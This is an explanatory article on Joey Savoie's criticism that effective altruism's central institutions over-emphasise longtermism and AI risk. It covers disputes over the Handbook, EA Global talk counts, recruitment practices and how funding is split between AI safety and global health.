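# Joey Savoie's criticism of effective altruism's concentration on longtermism and AI risk

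## Who is Joey Savoie, and what change in effective altruism is the criticism about?

Joey Savoie is a charity founder who has argued since 2018 that effective altruism's shared institutions focus too much on the distant future and the dangers of artificial intelligence, and that this harms other causes and the movement's own thinking. Savoie published most of these arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, while running an incubator that launches charities, mainly in global health and animal welfare.

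Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Savoie thinks the short definition of EA, doing as much good as possible with what you have, hardly sets it apart, because almost anyone would agree to that, he told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023). He sees EA as closer to the question of how to do the most good than to an answer to it, such as communism or environmentalism. In theory, the whole movement could pivot to a new cause if it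 learned that the new cause was better. Much of the criticism is about how far this is still true in practice.

### Causes, and the argument for the long term

People in EA divide their work into cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. The global health work consists largely of cheap, well-tested measures. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists bednets, seasonal malaria medicine, vitamin A and payments to families who vaccinate their babies. Animal welfare groups press companies to improve conditions for farm animals in their supply chains. Both causes are near-term, meaning that they mainly help people or animals alive now or soon. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and AI safety is the work meant to prevent it. People in EA also work on pandemics, including engineered ones.

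Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder, chooses between causes by looking at importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it attracts) and tractability (how much further money would help). Lead poisoning does well on all three. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, similar to malaria or tuberculosis. Philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving and its partners set up a fund in 2024. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels roughly 30% lower.

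Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. In outline the argument runs:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive today.
2. There may be a great many of them. If humanity lasts another hundred thousand years at today's number of births, about thirteen trillion people are still to come, roughly a hundred for everyone born so far.
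3. Some things people do now could change how those lives go, or whether they happen at all. The clearest case is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.
4. So improving the long-run future, above all by lowering existential risk, is a key moral priority.

The argument relies heavily on large numbers. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With thirteen trillion lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred thousand is worth 130 million lives in expectation. Greenberg and Savoie discussed where this kind of reasoning fails.

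Advanced AI comes in at the third step. Nolan and Forlini write that many people in EA believe the technology has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. But the case for AI safety no longer depends on longtermism. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says it is plausible that companies will develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work people can) by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. If that is right, most of the people at risk are already alive. An objection to one of Savoie's two targets, longtermism and the focus on AI, therefore may not apply to the other.

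### The bodies that act for the whole movement

EA has no elected leadership. Savoie's criticism is mostly about the few organisations whose work shapes the movement for everyone.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences, supports smaller ones that local members organise, and funds and advises hundreds of local groups. It also runs the Forum and has published the movement's introductory handbook. This work is called community building, which means recruiting and supporting people in the movement through groups, conferences, introductory texts and career advice. People disagree about whom CEA serves. In the comments on a 2024 post by its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, one reader compared members to a church's parishioners and thought CEA should change its name if it would not serve them. Another replied that it is the Centre for Effective Altruism, "not the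 Center for Effective Altruists".

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a career, advises people on how to do good through their work. It has a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advisers.

Open Philanthropy has been called Coefficient Giving since 18 November 2025. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. It funds more than a dozen causes, including air quality and housing, so the largest funder does not work only on AI.

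### The turn toward AI

AI was a priority for these institutions before Savoie criticized their focus on it. Coefficient Giving dates its AI safety funding to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. The amount of work the institutions did on other causes changed later. When Savoie first complained publicly, in 2018, 80,000 Hours still covered many causes.

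In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's biggest donors. Engagement with CEA's programmes fell in 2023 and 2024. CEA's board was open to a different direction while it looked for a new chief executive, but Robinson chose to keep the movement broad. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), Robinson wrote that EA is bigger than any one cause area, and that it is neither AI safety nor longtermism. On this view, EA's value lies in asking how best to help others and in the tools for answering that question.

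80,000 Hours, by contrast, announced on 20 March 2025 that it would focus its proactive effort on helping the arrival of AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Its reasons included that AGI might come soon, that there was a window to influence it before laws and norms became fixed, and that the organisation had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside other subjects. Existing articles would stay online, though perhaps less prominently, and the job board would still list roles outside AI but with a higher bar. The organisation would generally stop publishing new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

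This changed little for some of the staff, since the advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would do less community building for EA at large and little or no research into careers in other causes, and that those areas would be more neglected as a result. It pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers, Probably Good and CEA. It also expected criticism from people who disagree about how soon or how dangerous advanced AI will be, and from people who prefer an organisation that covers many causes, whatever they think about AI. Savoie's criticism is mostly of the second kind, so it is harder to answer with evidence of fast AI progress alone.

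Another critic's essay, *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, is blunter. It treats the shift as a declaration that the analysis is finished and that doing the most good now means steering AI. 80,000 Hours would reject that reading. It calls the strategy a "bet", says its values have not changed, and planned to identify signs that would show the bet was going wrong. Still, it set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course.

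Eight days after the announcement, Robinson and Howie (2025) published CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 in *Stewardship*. The strategy was again principles-first, so two of the movement's central institutions had now made opposite choices about whether to specialise.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), which grew out of a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders, MacAskill describes EA as partly "getting eaten" by the field of AI safety. He reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some people respond by treating EA as a legacy movement that can fade away, while others want to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill rejects both responses and proposes a third, in which EA takes on the whole transition to a world with AGI as a major mission and continues its work on its present causes.

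In practice, MacAskill would add problems such as the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups and the governance of space to the movement's list. As a rough target, he suggests that 30% or more of its teaching material cover causes outside global health, animal welfare, AI safety and pandemics, and that perhaps 15% of people mainly work on such causes for now, rising later to 30% or more. His two main reasons are that these problems are large and almost nobody is being trained to work on them, and that EA has lost its intellectual direction and needs new questions. His biggest reservation is that few organisations in the new fields can take people on, so most of those interested would have to start elsewhere and switch later.

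MacAskill also worries that "principles-first" can become a cover for promoting the same causes as before. He and Savoie agree that people and money should spread over more causes, but they differ on which ones. Most of the causes MacAskill would add concern AI, and he would like about half of EA's public online debate to be about the transition to AGI. If EA took his advice, it would have more causes and could easily spend more of its attention on AI than it does today.

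By late 2026 the signs were mixed. *Building sustainable momentum* (Robinson and Howie, 2026) reports that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, reversing the earlier decline. The 80,000 Hours website gave AI careers their own main section (80,000 Hours, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*), but kept factory farming and global health on its list of core problems. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

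Outsiders had come to see EA and AI safety as the same thing. In September 2026 Trump administration officials attacked EA by name as part of their case against regulating AI, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Olvera, who went to an EA conference in 2017, complained the next month that people now know the movement for saying AI will kill everyone, a view many of its members do not share. Savoie had been warning of something close to this since 2018, though Olvera blames the administration, the media and the silence of other members more than EA's own institutions.

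### Savoie's work and interests

Savoie has spent most of his career starting charities and helping others start them. He co-founded Charity Science, which raised money for high-impact charities, and then Charity Science Health, which used mobile phones and behavioural nudges to raise vaccination rates in India. His next organisation was Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact (AIM), which he compares to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

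AIM's researchers look for promising charity ideas, and its incubator accepts people who don't yet have an idea or a co-founder. Over about two months, the programme pairs participants as co-founders, trains them and helps with obstacles such as registration and a first grant. The new charities then become independent, so that a weak one can fail without harming the others. Savoie told Clearer Thinking that perhaps two in twenty participants would have founded a charity without the programme. By AIM's own assessment, of every five charities launched, about two became big successes, two were uncertain and one closed.

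Savoie sets a high bar for new projects. If a new charity draws its funding from other charities, he thinks it has to be more effective than the median one to be worth starting, and one that is half as effective as the median may leave the world worse off. His concern is crowding out, where one project's growth leaves others with less money, staff or attention than they would otherwise have had. He applied this reasoning to his own charities before it became part of the dispute over AI.

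In March 2025, after about seven years as chief executive, Savoie announced a move to AIM's board. His main reasons, given in *Joey/AIM transition announcement*, were AIM's stability, his counterfactual impact (what he added that a successor would not) and being better suited to founding organisations than running them. AIM (2025) named Samantha Kagel, until then its chief programmes officer, as chief executive from 1 December. In January 2026 Savoie announced Elevate Philanthropy, a consultancy of three to six people. Savoie (2026) writes in *My Career Plan* that Elevate takes on short projects for funders and produces results that other funders can also use, such as a published method for evaluating a foundation.

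Savoie's organisation, AIM, recruits and raises money from the same pool as AI safety groups. That pool is small, at least for some jobs. Robinson and Howie report that organisations across EA compete fiercely for the few communications staff with the right background, values and skills. Savoie has written in forum comments that charities worry too much about funding and too little about talent, and that many poorer countries lack the university groups and chapters that later produce founders and senior staff. If AI safety groups replace EA groups on campuses elsewhere, AIM could lose some of its supply of these people. It now also competes for founders with Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, open in September 2026, which calls for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives.

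Savoie has first-hand experience of this market for people and money, and AIM would gain if the movement's institutions promoted AI less. The main texts all date from when he ran AIM. His change of job has reduced this conflict of interest but not removed it, because he sits on AIM's board and thinks a pluralistic outlook is an advantage in advising philanthropists.

Four texts make up the criticism, and a fifth touches on it:

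- 2018: a forum post on representativeness, Savoie's term for how well material presented as EA matches what a broad selection of its members think.
- 2023: a forum post on how the movement recruits.
- 20 April 2023: the Clearer Thinking interview, whose topics include whether too many EA organisations have left near-term causes for long-term ones.
- 11 November 2024: Savoie's *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*, a forum post in favour of backing several top causes at once.
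- 25 January 2026: *My Career Plan*, mainly about Elevate, in which Savoie professes sympathy for "a more pluralistic worldview".

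## What did Savoie say was wrong with how the movement presented itself?

Savoie's first public complaint was about labelling. Savoie (2018), in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, argued that anything presented as EA in general should be representative of its members. A Fair Trade enthusiast who said that EA is all about Fair Trade would misrepresent the movement, even if they had used EA's own methods to conclude that Fair Trade was the best cause. The same applies to AI risk, so a reader can accept the complaint and still think AI risk is the most important problem.

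### The Handbook, the money and the local groups

Savoie's first example was the second edition of CEA's *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a free collection of essays and talks for newcomers that came out in May 2018. He quoted a reader who calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes. The articles on animals and global poverty spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose those causes.

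The reader had posted this under Max Dalton's *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018), along with a comparison to the EA Survey, a questionnaire open to anyone in the movement. Only 16% of respondents put AI first. Among those working full-time at a non-profit, 11% chose AI, 44% poverty and 6% animal welfare.

Another commenter replied by counting the staff at 17 organisations that had sent updates to the EA newsletter. About 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% on global poverty and 12% on animals. By that measure, 45.7% for AI isn't far off. But the method misses anyone who went to work on poverty at an ordinary development charity or a government department for EA reasons, since those employers have no reason to send the newsletter updates. It also uses CEA's own staff as evidence that CEA's handbook was fair, although removing CEA and 80,000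 Hours only lowers the far-future share to 61%. The commenter doubted that a headcount should decide how many pages each cause gets, and also argued that the most involved people favour AI because they have better access to the arguments, and that the arguments support it.

Savoie's example about money was the claim that the EA movement is not short of funding. He thought this was true of work on the far future and that people should limit the claim to that work, so that only those who care about the far future would think less of earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). He didn't spell out the harm, but presumably someone who cares about malaria hears the general claim and stops donating.

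Savoie wrote that local chapter building was "fairly tightly controlled" and aimed heavily at producing people focused on AI and the far future. A CEA employee who had helped start a group asked what was controlled. This person could remember only one request to focus on a single cause, and it came from Giving What We Can when that organization worked solely on global poverty. Savoie then conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had been told not to run a group on another cause, and that his own experience of starting a group was long ago. He had heard about social pressure and a sense that groups got more money and attention if they leaned toward the far future.

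Savoie's point about money had merit. Around that time, CEA judged groups for its community building grants mainly by how many of their members applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached an interview, according to criteria that a forum commenter quoted in 2022. CEA based its list of suitable roles on 80,000 Hours' priority paths, which were mostly longtermist.

Savoie also named some places that he thought got the balance right: the EA Forum, a Facebook group for EA jobs, the movement's Wikipedia page and *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 introduction to EA. Many people write the first three, rather than a single organisation. Dalton, who edited the Handbook, thought *Doing Good Better* was the easier introduction but preferred the Handbook's content, because it better reflected "our best current understanding of which causes to prioritize". Most of the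 later argument returns to whether an introduction should reflect what members think, as Savoie wanted, or what CEA thought was true, as Dalton wanted.

### Counting the talks at EA Global

Savoie's remaining example was EA Global, which he thought was easy to measure. He counted the hours of talks on each cause in 2018. Amy, CEA's curator for the conference, replied in the comments on his post with a very different count.

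| | Savoie: hours | Savoie: share of the three causes | Curator: share of all talks | Curator: share of the three causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 3 | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Animals | 4.5 | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| AI and other existential or catastrophic risks | 11.5 | 61% | 25% | 42% |
| General, policy and other topics | left out | – | 39% | – |

About half of the gap between 61% and 25% comes from the general talks. Savoie left out talks on EA in general and calculated each share from the three causes only, while the curator counted every talk. Without the general, policy and other talks, existential risk's share of the curator's count rises from 25% to 42%.

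The rest of the gap must come from how each sorted the talks, or from Savoie counting hours while the curator may have counted talks. If Savoie counted everything the curator called "policy" or "other" as existential risk, the curator's figures would give 57%, close to Savoie's 61%. The curator linked to a categorisation of every talk, but Savoie gave only totals, so the cause of the gap is hard to check.

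These talks are hard to classify. Savoie said the general ones were often effectively about existential risk, and gave 80,000 Hours' career advice as an example. A talk with a general title has much the same effect as a talk on AI if it steers most of the audience toward AI. Savoie's count also understated the far future's share in one respect, because he included two hours on animals in the far future under ordinary animal welfare. Reclassifying them would bring the far future to 13.5 of 19 hours, or 71%.

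Global poverty got the least time of the three causes by both counts, though it was by far the most popular of them among the non-profit staff in the EA Survey. Animal welfare, which 6% of those staff put first, got more than its share. So the curator's figures also support the complaint about poverty, but not a general complaint about near-term causes.

The count of hours also leaves out who was speaking. One commenter complained that the main animal welfare speaker in 2016 was a researcher on parrot intelligence who seemed uninformed about animal welfare, even that of birds. The curator agreed that the choice of animal speakers in 2015 and 2016 "left a lot to be desired", and said that about 25 outside advisers now helped with the programme. When readers asked who the advisers were, the curator wanted to check with them before naming them. A later request for the names got no reply in the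 thread.

### The feedback loop

Savoie went to only every second EA Global, and wrote that many leaders of EA's poverty work did not go at all. He thought the problem fed itself:

1. The conference gives most of its time to existential risk.
2. People who work on other causes get less out of it, and some stop coming.
3. Those who still come find fewer people to talk to about their cause, so more of them leave.
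4. A few years later somebody surveys the attendees, finds that most favour existential risk, and reports this as what people in EA think.

The organisers can then cite the survey as a reason to keep the programme as it is. In an invented example, half of 100 attendees prioritise existential risk and half prioritise near-term causes. If a fifth of the remaining near-term supporters drop out each year and everyone else stays, about 26 near-term supporters are left after three years. Support for existential risk has then risen from 50% to 66% without anyone changing their mind.

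Michael Plant, who had already written about the gap between what EA organisations advertise and what they believe, seemed to be on the way out too. Plant felt that near-term projects were "being squeezed out of EA" and wondered when there would be no point in taking part: "I give it 2 years." (Plant was still arguing about it on the forum in 2022.)

### Three remedies

Savoie offered three remedies and listed the drawbacks of each.

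- **A low bar for everyone.** Anyone could publish a handbook devoted to one cause and call it an EA handbook. This is easy to do, and the versions that represent people best should spread furthest. But it leaves the movement open to co-option, for example by an *EA Fair Trade handbook*.
- **A high bar for everyone.** Anything branded as representing EA would give at least 20% of its space to each of existential risk, animals and poverty, and would not favour one organisation or approach. This makes EA hard to co-opt, but the ratios are hard to calculate and would have to change whenever a new cause joined the list.
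- **Cause indifference among community builders.** Organisations that build the movement would try not to favour any cause, and would consult each other before holding events or publishing material in EA's name. This would avoid duplicated outreach and keep the movement open to causes nobody has found yet. But most established organisations already favour some cause, and nobody could enforce the rule.

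The 20% floor doesn't follow from Savoie's definition of representativeness. If 6% of members put animal welfare first, a handbook that mirrored them would give it about 6% of the pages. The floor would give it more than three times that, so it works as a protection for minority causes. It also leaves room for only five causes. And it would not have settled the argument about EA Global. If the general talks are left out, the conference passes on the curator's figures but fails on Savoie's, which put poverty at 16%.

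A commenter who studied the efficiency of scientific research worried that hard rules about what counts as representative would do more harm than good, because people disagree deeply and for good reasons. They were also unhappy with how EA organisations chose AI safety projects to fund. They would have been uncomfortable with a rulebook stating that people in EA support such research, and thought cause indifference sounded better.

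Another commenter thought Savoie had understated the problem. They argued that even if 90% of experienced members agreed on one cause, concentrating on it would make the movement worse at debating causes and switching to a better one. This objection is stronger than Savoie's because it would apply even to a handbook that matched members' views perfectly.

Some people who wanted more room for other causes didn't think existential risk was getting too much. A commenter who worked with the research group Rethink Priorities was comfortable with roughly half of EA's resources going to it, given how bad extinction would be, but wanted more effort spent on finding out whether the work was any good. Someone else pointed out that longtermism was misrepresented too, because people often treated it as the same thing as preventing extinction, which left out longtermists who mainly want to prevent vast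 amounts of future suffering.

### Members' views or leaders' judgement?

Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe (2018) replied for CEA on 14 August in *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit*. They wrote that the movement should be "cause-impartial, but not cause-agnostic", meaning that it should start without favourites and then choose causes by their expected impact. They divided CEA's work into descriptive work, which reflects what people in EA are doing, and prescriptive work, which reflects CEA's best guess about what matters most. They said that resources for the whole movement, including the forum and EA Global, should tend toward the descriptive. This conceded a good deal to Savoie, since EA Global was one of his main examples.

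But they were unsure whom CEA should represent. It might have to work on issues that experts think unimportant if it followed everyone who identifies with EA, or might ignore what most members care about if it followed community leaders. They expected some mixture of the two to be best but did not know what it would look like. They also admitted that people who seek advice can easily choose advisers who think like them. Relations between CEA and Savoie were not hostile, and CEA was finalising a $100,000 grant to his Charity Entrepreneurship at the time.

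The most direct challenge to Savoie's picture came in May 2020, when a writer at 80,000 Hours posted an analysis on the forum comparing the 2019 EA Survey with a poll of about 30 people at the Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting. Savoie had warned in 2018 against treating "leaders" picked by one organisation as a fair sample. The meeting's organisers acknowledged in *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* that the 2019 event "did skew longtermist".

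On average, the leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to longtermist causes, 24% to near-term causes and 20% to "meta" work such as research on priorities. Of the roughly 450 survey respondents who rated their own involvement in EA 5 out of 5, 48% named a longtermist cause as the most important, 24% a near-term one and 28% meta work. The two questions differ, since someone can think a cause is second-best and still want to fund it, but the answers are close. Including people who rated themselves 4 changed the split to 43% longtermist and 33% near-term. The leaders differed more from people who rated themselves 3, whose favourite causes were global poverty (30%) and climate change (just under 20%).

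Savoie had suggested surveying everyone on the forum, and perhaps giving more weight to people who had been involved for longer. The 2019 data favoured the leaders on both counts, since forum users' priorities were close to theirs and people with more years in EA leaned further toward longtermism.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few leaders were out of step with the people most committed to EA. It is not evidence against the feedback loop, which would produce the same result. If people who prefer other causes leave or drift to the edges, those still at the centre will agree with the leaders. Commenters immediately raised this objection, and Plant added that agreement is not worth much if it comes from dissenters leaving. But persuasion would also produce this result, because if the arguments for longtermism are good, the people who have spent longest with them should be the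 most likely to accept them.

A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish people changing their minds from people leaving, because most of those who left don't fill it in. Some persuasion certainly happened. One of the people who ran the survey replied that many people had switched to longtermist causes, especially AI, and that forum users' views had been fairly stable since 2017, but thought it quite possible that non-longtermists had been dropping out before then. Another commenter described a third possibility, that some people stay agnostic but go along with the community's preferences, which looks just like a change of mind from outside.

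Later surveys suggest that some people do pull back because they disagree with the movement's priorities. In one, 12% of those whose interest in EA had fallen cited a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's, while 18% cited being too busy. In *Updates on community health survey results*, which covers the period after FTX's collapse, 22% of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction rated cause prioritisation as very important, and 16% gave the same rating to too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. So the loop is probably real, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the shift. Showing that would require following the same people for years, including after they left.

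The 2020 analysis also concluded that it would be reasonable to design EA Global around the priorities of the 2,000 or so most engaged people, and that future decisions should be based on the community as it is now. If Savoie is right about the loop, decisions like these sustain it. But the writer had a good argument against reflecting newcomers' priorities instead. If introductions focus on climate change and global health while the people at the centre mostly work on something else, newcomers will feel tricked when they find out. 80,000 Hours had therefore decided to state its priorities openly. Savoie could agree with that openness, because he objected to presenting one group's priorities as the whole movement's.

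### What happened to the Handbook and the conference

Dalton first said the Handbook's contents reflected CEA's best guess that the long-term future should come first. A day later, after more criticism, Dalton apologised for how the Handbook had come across and said AI risk needed more articles because it was unfamiliar and easy to misunderstand. The Handbook included reasons against animal and poverty work because of a format that the main article on the long-term future also used. The AI pieces were mostly conference talks and did not follow it. Both of Dalton's explanations for the emphasis may be true, but only the second is compatible with an introduction that is neutral between causes.

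In a comment on Savoie's post, Dalton named three mistakes: consulting too few people, not making clear that the Handbook was CEA's own selection, and including too little engaging material on poverty and animals. Dalton promised a new edition with more on both, but the following May Gaensbauer (2019) was still asking for one in *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook*. CEA later listed the Handbook's second edition among its mistakes, saying it "actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff".

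The third edition was more balanced, though critics disagreed about how much. Its editor counted three near-term sections, four longtermist ones (including career choice) and one neutral. A critic replied that most of the required reading in the "near-term" sections was about general ideas such as triage and empathy, while the longtermist sections argued for particular causes. The editor had written to four people from the global development and animal welfare side, and two sent useful comments.

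By 2022 Dalton was running CEA and wanted material such as the Handbook and the EA Global programme to reflect the range of expert views on which causes matter most. Dalton's best guess was that 70–80% of this would be work on existential risk or the long-term future. This was a big change from CEA's position four years earlier, that shared resources should mostly describe the movement. CEA had tried a couple of times, without success, to commission a proper survey of people who had spent over a year thinking about causes. Commenters doubted that a survey would help, because the research jobs in this field were mostly at longtermist institutes. Plant compared counting their staff as independent experts to checking the day's news by reading more copies of the same newspaper.

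EA Global London 2022 drew similar complaints. The organisers emailed attendees beforehand about MacAskill's new book on longtermism and gave out bookmarks for it at registration. Another commenter thought CEA would have promoted any book by a founder of the movement.

In 2024, commenters on Robinson's post about CEA's principles-first approach again debated whom CEA answers to in running EA Global. One, who had helped found the conference, said that CEA had relied on its position as the movement's coordinator to establish it, and had taken over an earlier conference because both organisers wanted a single annual gathering. This commenter concluded that CEA had a duty to consider members' preferences. Another thought CEA could run its conference as it liked, since anyone else could organise a better one. On this view, the rare occasion when so many members are in one city belongs to the community,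 so CEA's duty is to cooperate with people who want to hold other events at the same time.

Robinson had also mentioned that most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned with global catastrophic risks, and thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare.

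## Does the focus on AI risk take people and money from other causes?

In *Effective altruism organizations should avoid using “polarizing techniques”* (June 2023), Savoie objected to strategies that alienate people from the wider EA movement or cut their ties to it. Groups do this when they push their own view too hard or aggressively dismiss other views.

Savoie's main example was his own charity, Charity Entrepreneurship. If he met a talented person at a party who wanted a more useful career and had never heard of EA, he could press them so hard to found a charity through his programme that they would either do it or want nothing more to do with EA. He could see the temptation, because Charity Entrepreneurship measured its impact by how many great charities it started. If he sent the person to the careers organisation Probably Good and they went into policy, that would add nothing to its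 measured impact.

None of Savoie's examples involves AI or longtermism, though a commenter brought up longtermism. He wrote that groups do this to donors as well as to people changing careers, and that the disagreement is usually about which cause to support. He had often seen one part of the movement dismiss people whose skills another part would have valued. The post is therefore little evidence that AI groups behave worse than others, although a hard sell presumably does more damage when a bigger recruiter uses it.

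### What a hard sell costs

According to Savoie, someone put off by one group is less likely to join another and may become an active critic. They also tell friends and colleagues, some of whom might have been a much better fit. Other groups then copy the hard sell. Savoie felt more pressure to hard-sell charity founding if everyone else was hard-selling their own career path, and people could end up in whichever career they heard about first. People also commonly switch areas after years in one, so a group that drives newcomers away loses people who would have come round to its cause later.

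An invented example shows why a group might not notice the harm. A gentle approach to 100 newcomers brings 10 into the group and 20 into other parts of EA. A hard sell brings 13 into the group but only 5 into other parts of EA. A group that counts only its own recruits would see a gain of three, even though EA as a whole would have twelve fewer. Savoie offered no such figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

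Savoie wrote that Charity Entrepreneurship tried to do better. It asked participants to compare founding a charity with their other options, and advised some people it had accepted not to take part. It also introduced funders to philanthropists in areas it did not cover. In a forum comment, he also said he disliked EA outreach to people under 20, partly because it felt like targeting the naive and partly because young people have years to lose interest before they achieve much. He admitted that he would have benefited from hearing about EA in his teens.

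Dalton agreed with the 2023 post but preferred a positive version, in which groups direct people to whichever part of the movement suits them. Savoie wanted something stronger, because a large donor can look like a potential fit for almost any field. He argued that groups also have to consider how far they push such donors, and that nobody should treat talented people as second-class or unintelligent because they disagree.

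Linda Linsefors, who works in AI safety, said a local organiser had told them that continued funding from CEA depended on how many people the organiser directed toward longtermist careers. Linsefors thought this was bad if true. Another commenter compared it to a military recruiter who presents every branch of the armed forces but secretly gets credit only for Navy recruits.

Rob Gledhill, the head of CEA's groups team, replied that CEA and its funders cared about career changes but that CEA also valued many other things, such as whether groups were welcoming. A reader who had heard the same story from several people asked how the team would value one person joining a top GiveWell charity against one joining a top AI charity. Gledhill did not give a comparison. He said the team used rules of thumb to compare outcomes but had no fixed ratio between the values of different jobs, and that it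 could not fully explain its reasoning because too much depended on sensitive judgements. Savoie suggested a template that might let CEA explain more without revealing confidential details.

Linsefors's report is therefore unconfirmed, though what it describes resembles the older grant criteria, which rewarded groups for moving members toward mostly longtermist jobs. People are also put off by things other than AI. Someone from EA for Christians wrote that some altruistic people avoid EA because it seems hostile to religion, and that some Christians in EA hide their faith for fear of harming their careers.

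### New, reused and lost people

In another forum comment, Savoie distinguished between organisations that bring new talent into the movement, those that reuse people already in it, and those that turn people off. He thought the differences between organisations were large, and that each organisation's effect was fairly consistent. His example of the first kind was Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity. He often saw its former staff go on to useful jobs they might not have taken otherwise. He was thinking of hiring more than outreach, and didn't say where AI safety organisations belonged.

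Whether AI safety work crowds out other causes depends on whom it recruits and whom it puts off. If an AI safety group hires a software engineer who had no interest in EA, other causes lose nothing. If it hires an animal charity's operations manager, the movement stays the same size, but the animal charity has a vacancy. If its recruiter puts off someone who would have founded a health charity, that charity is never founded, and nobody records the loss.

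### Has the money moved?

A cause's funding can grow even as its share of the total falls, but it might have grown more without competition from AI safety. If a funder gives $20 million to AI safety and $80 million to other causes, and later gives $100 million to AI safety and $100 million to the others, the other causes' share drops from 80% to 50%, but they receive $20 million more. Whether AI crowded them out depends on what they would have received if the funder had never taken up AI. If they would have received $130 million, AI cost them $30 million even though their budget grew. If they would have received $80 million, perhaps because the new money came from donors who arrived through AI, they gained $20 million.

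Global health and animal welfare now receive a smaller share of EA's money than they once did, though both received more dollars in 2022 than in 2012. One forum user estimates that global health received nearly all of EA's money in 2012 and about 54% in 2022. Animal welfare's share fell from a peak of 16% in 2019 to perhaps 5%.

The newest figures for AI come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. GiveWell is the best comparison for global health because it recommends grants on behalf of many donors, including Coefficient Giving.

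| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |
| GiveWell, all donors | $397m | $427m | about $1bn expected |

Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. That puts AI safety at about a quarter of the total in 2024 and about a third in 2025. Giving to everything else also grew, from about $500 million to $650 million. These estimates are rough, since the AI figures are for commitments and Berger may have counted the total differently, but they fit the pattern of the invented funder, with other causes getting a smaller share of a larger total.

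The evidence from 2025 supports Savoie's side of the argument most strongly. AI safety funding doubled that year while the money GiveWell directed rose by only 8%, even though development aid from governments fell by more than 20%, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). But GiveWell also raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026), up from the $415 million it reported for the year before. This was far more than it directed, which suggests donations were not the only limit on its grants. GiveWell also needed people to find and check them, and its research team has since grown from 38 to 79 in about two years.

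Global health then caught up in commitments in 2026, though grants lagged behind. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year to $1 billion. On 30 November Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. By that date Coefficient Giving had funded $373.4 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, hardly more than the $352 million it committed to AI safety in August alone.

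GiveWell also lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness for grants in early 2026, from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The change may allow about $90 million of grants that it would not otherwise have made. GiveWell sets the minimum at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything that qualifies, so the minimum should have risen if AI were leaving global health short of money. GiveWell still says it has far more good opportunities than funding.

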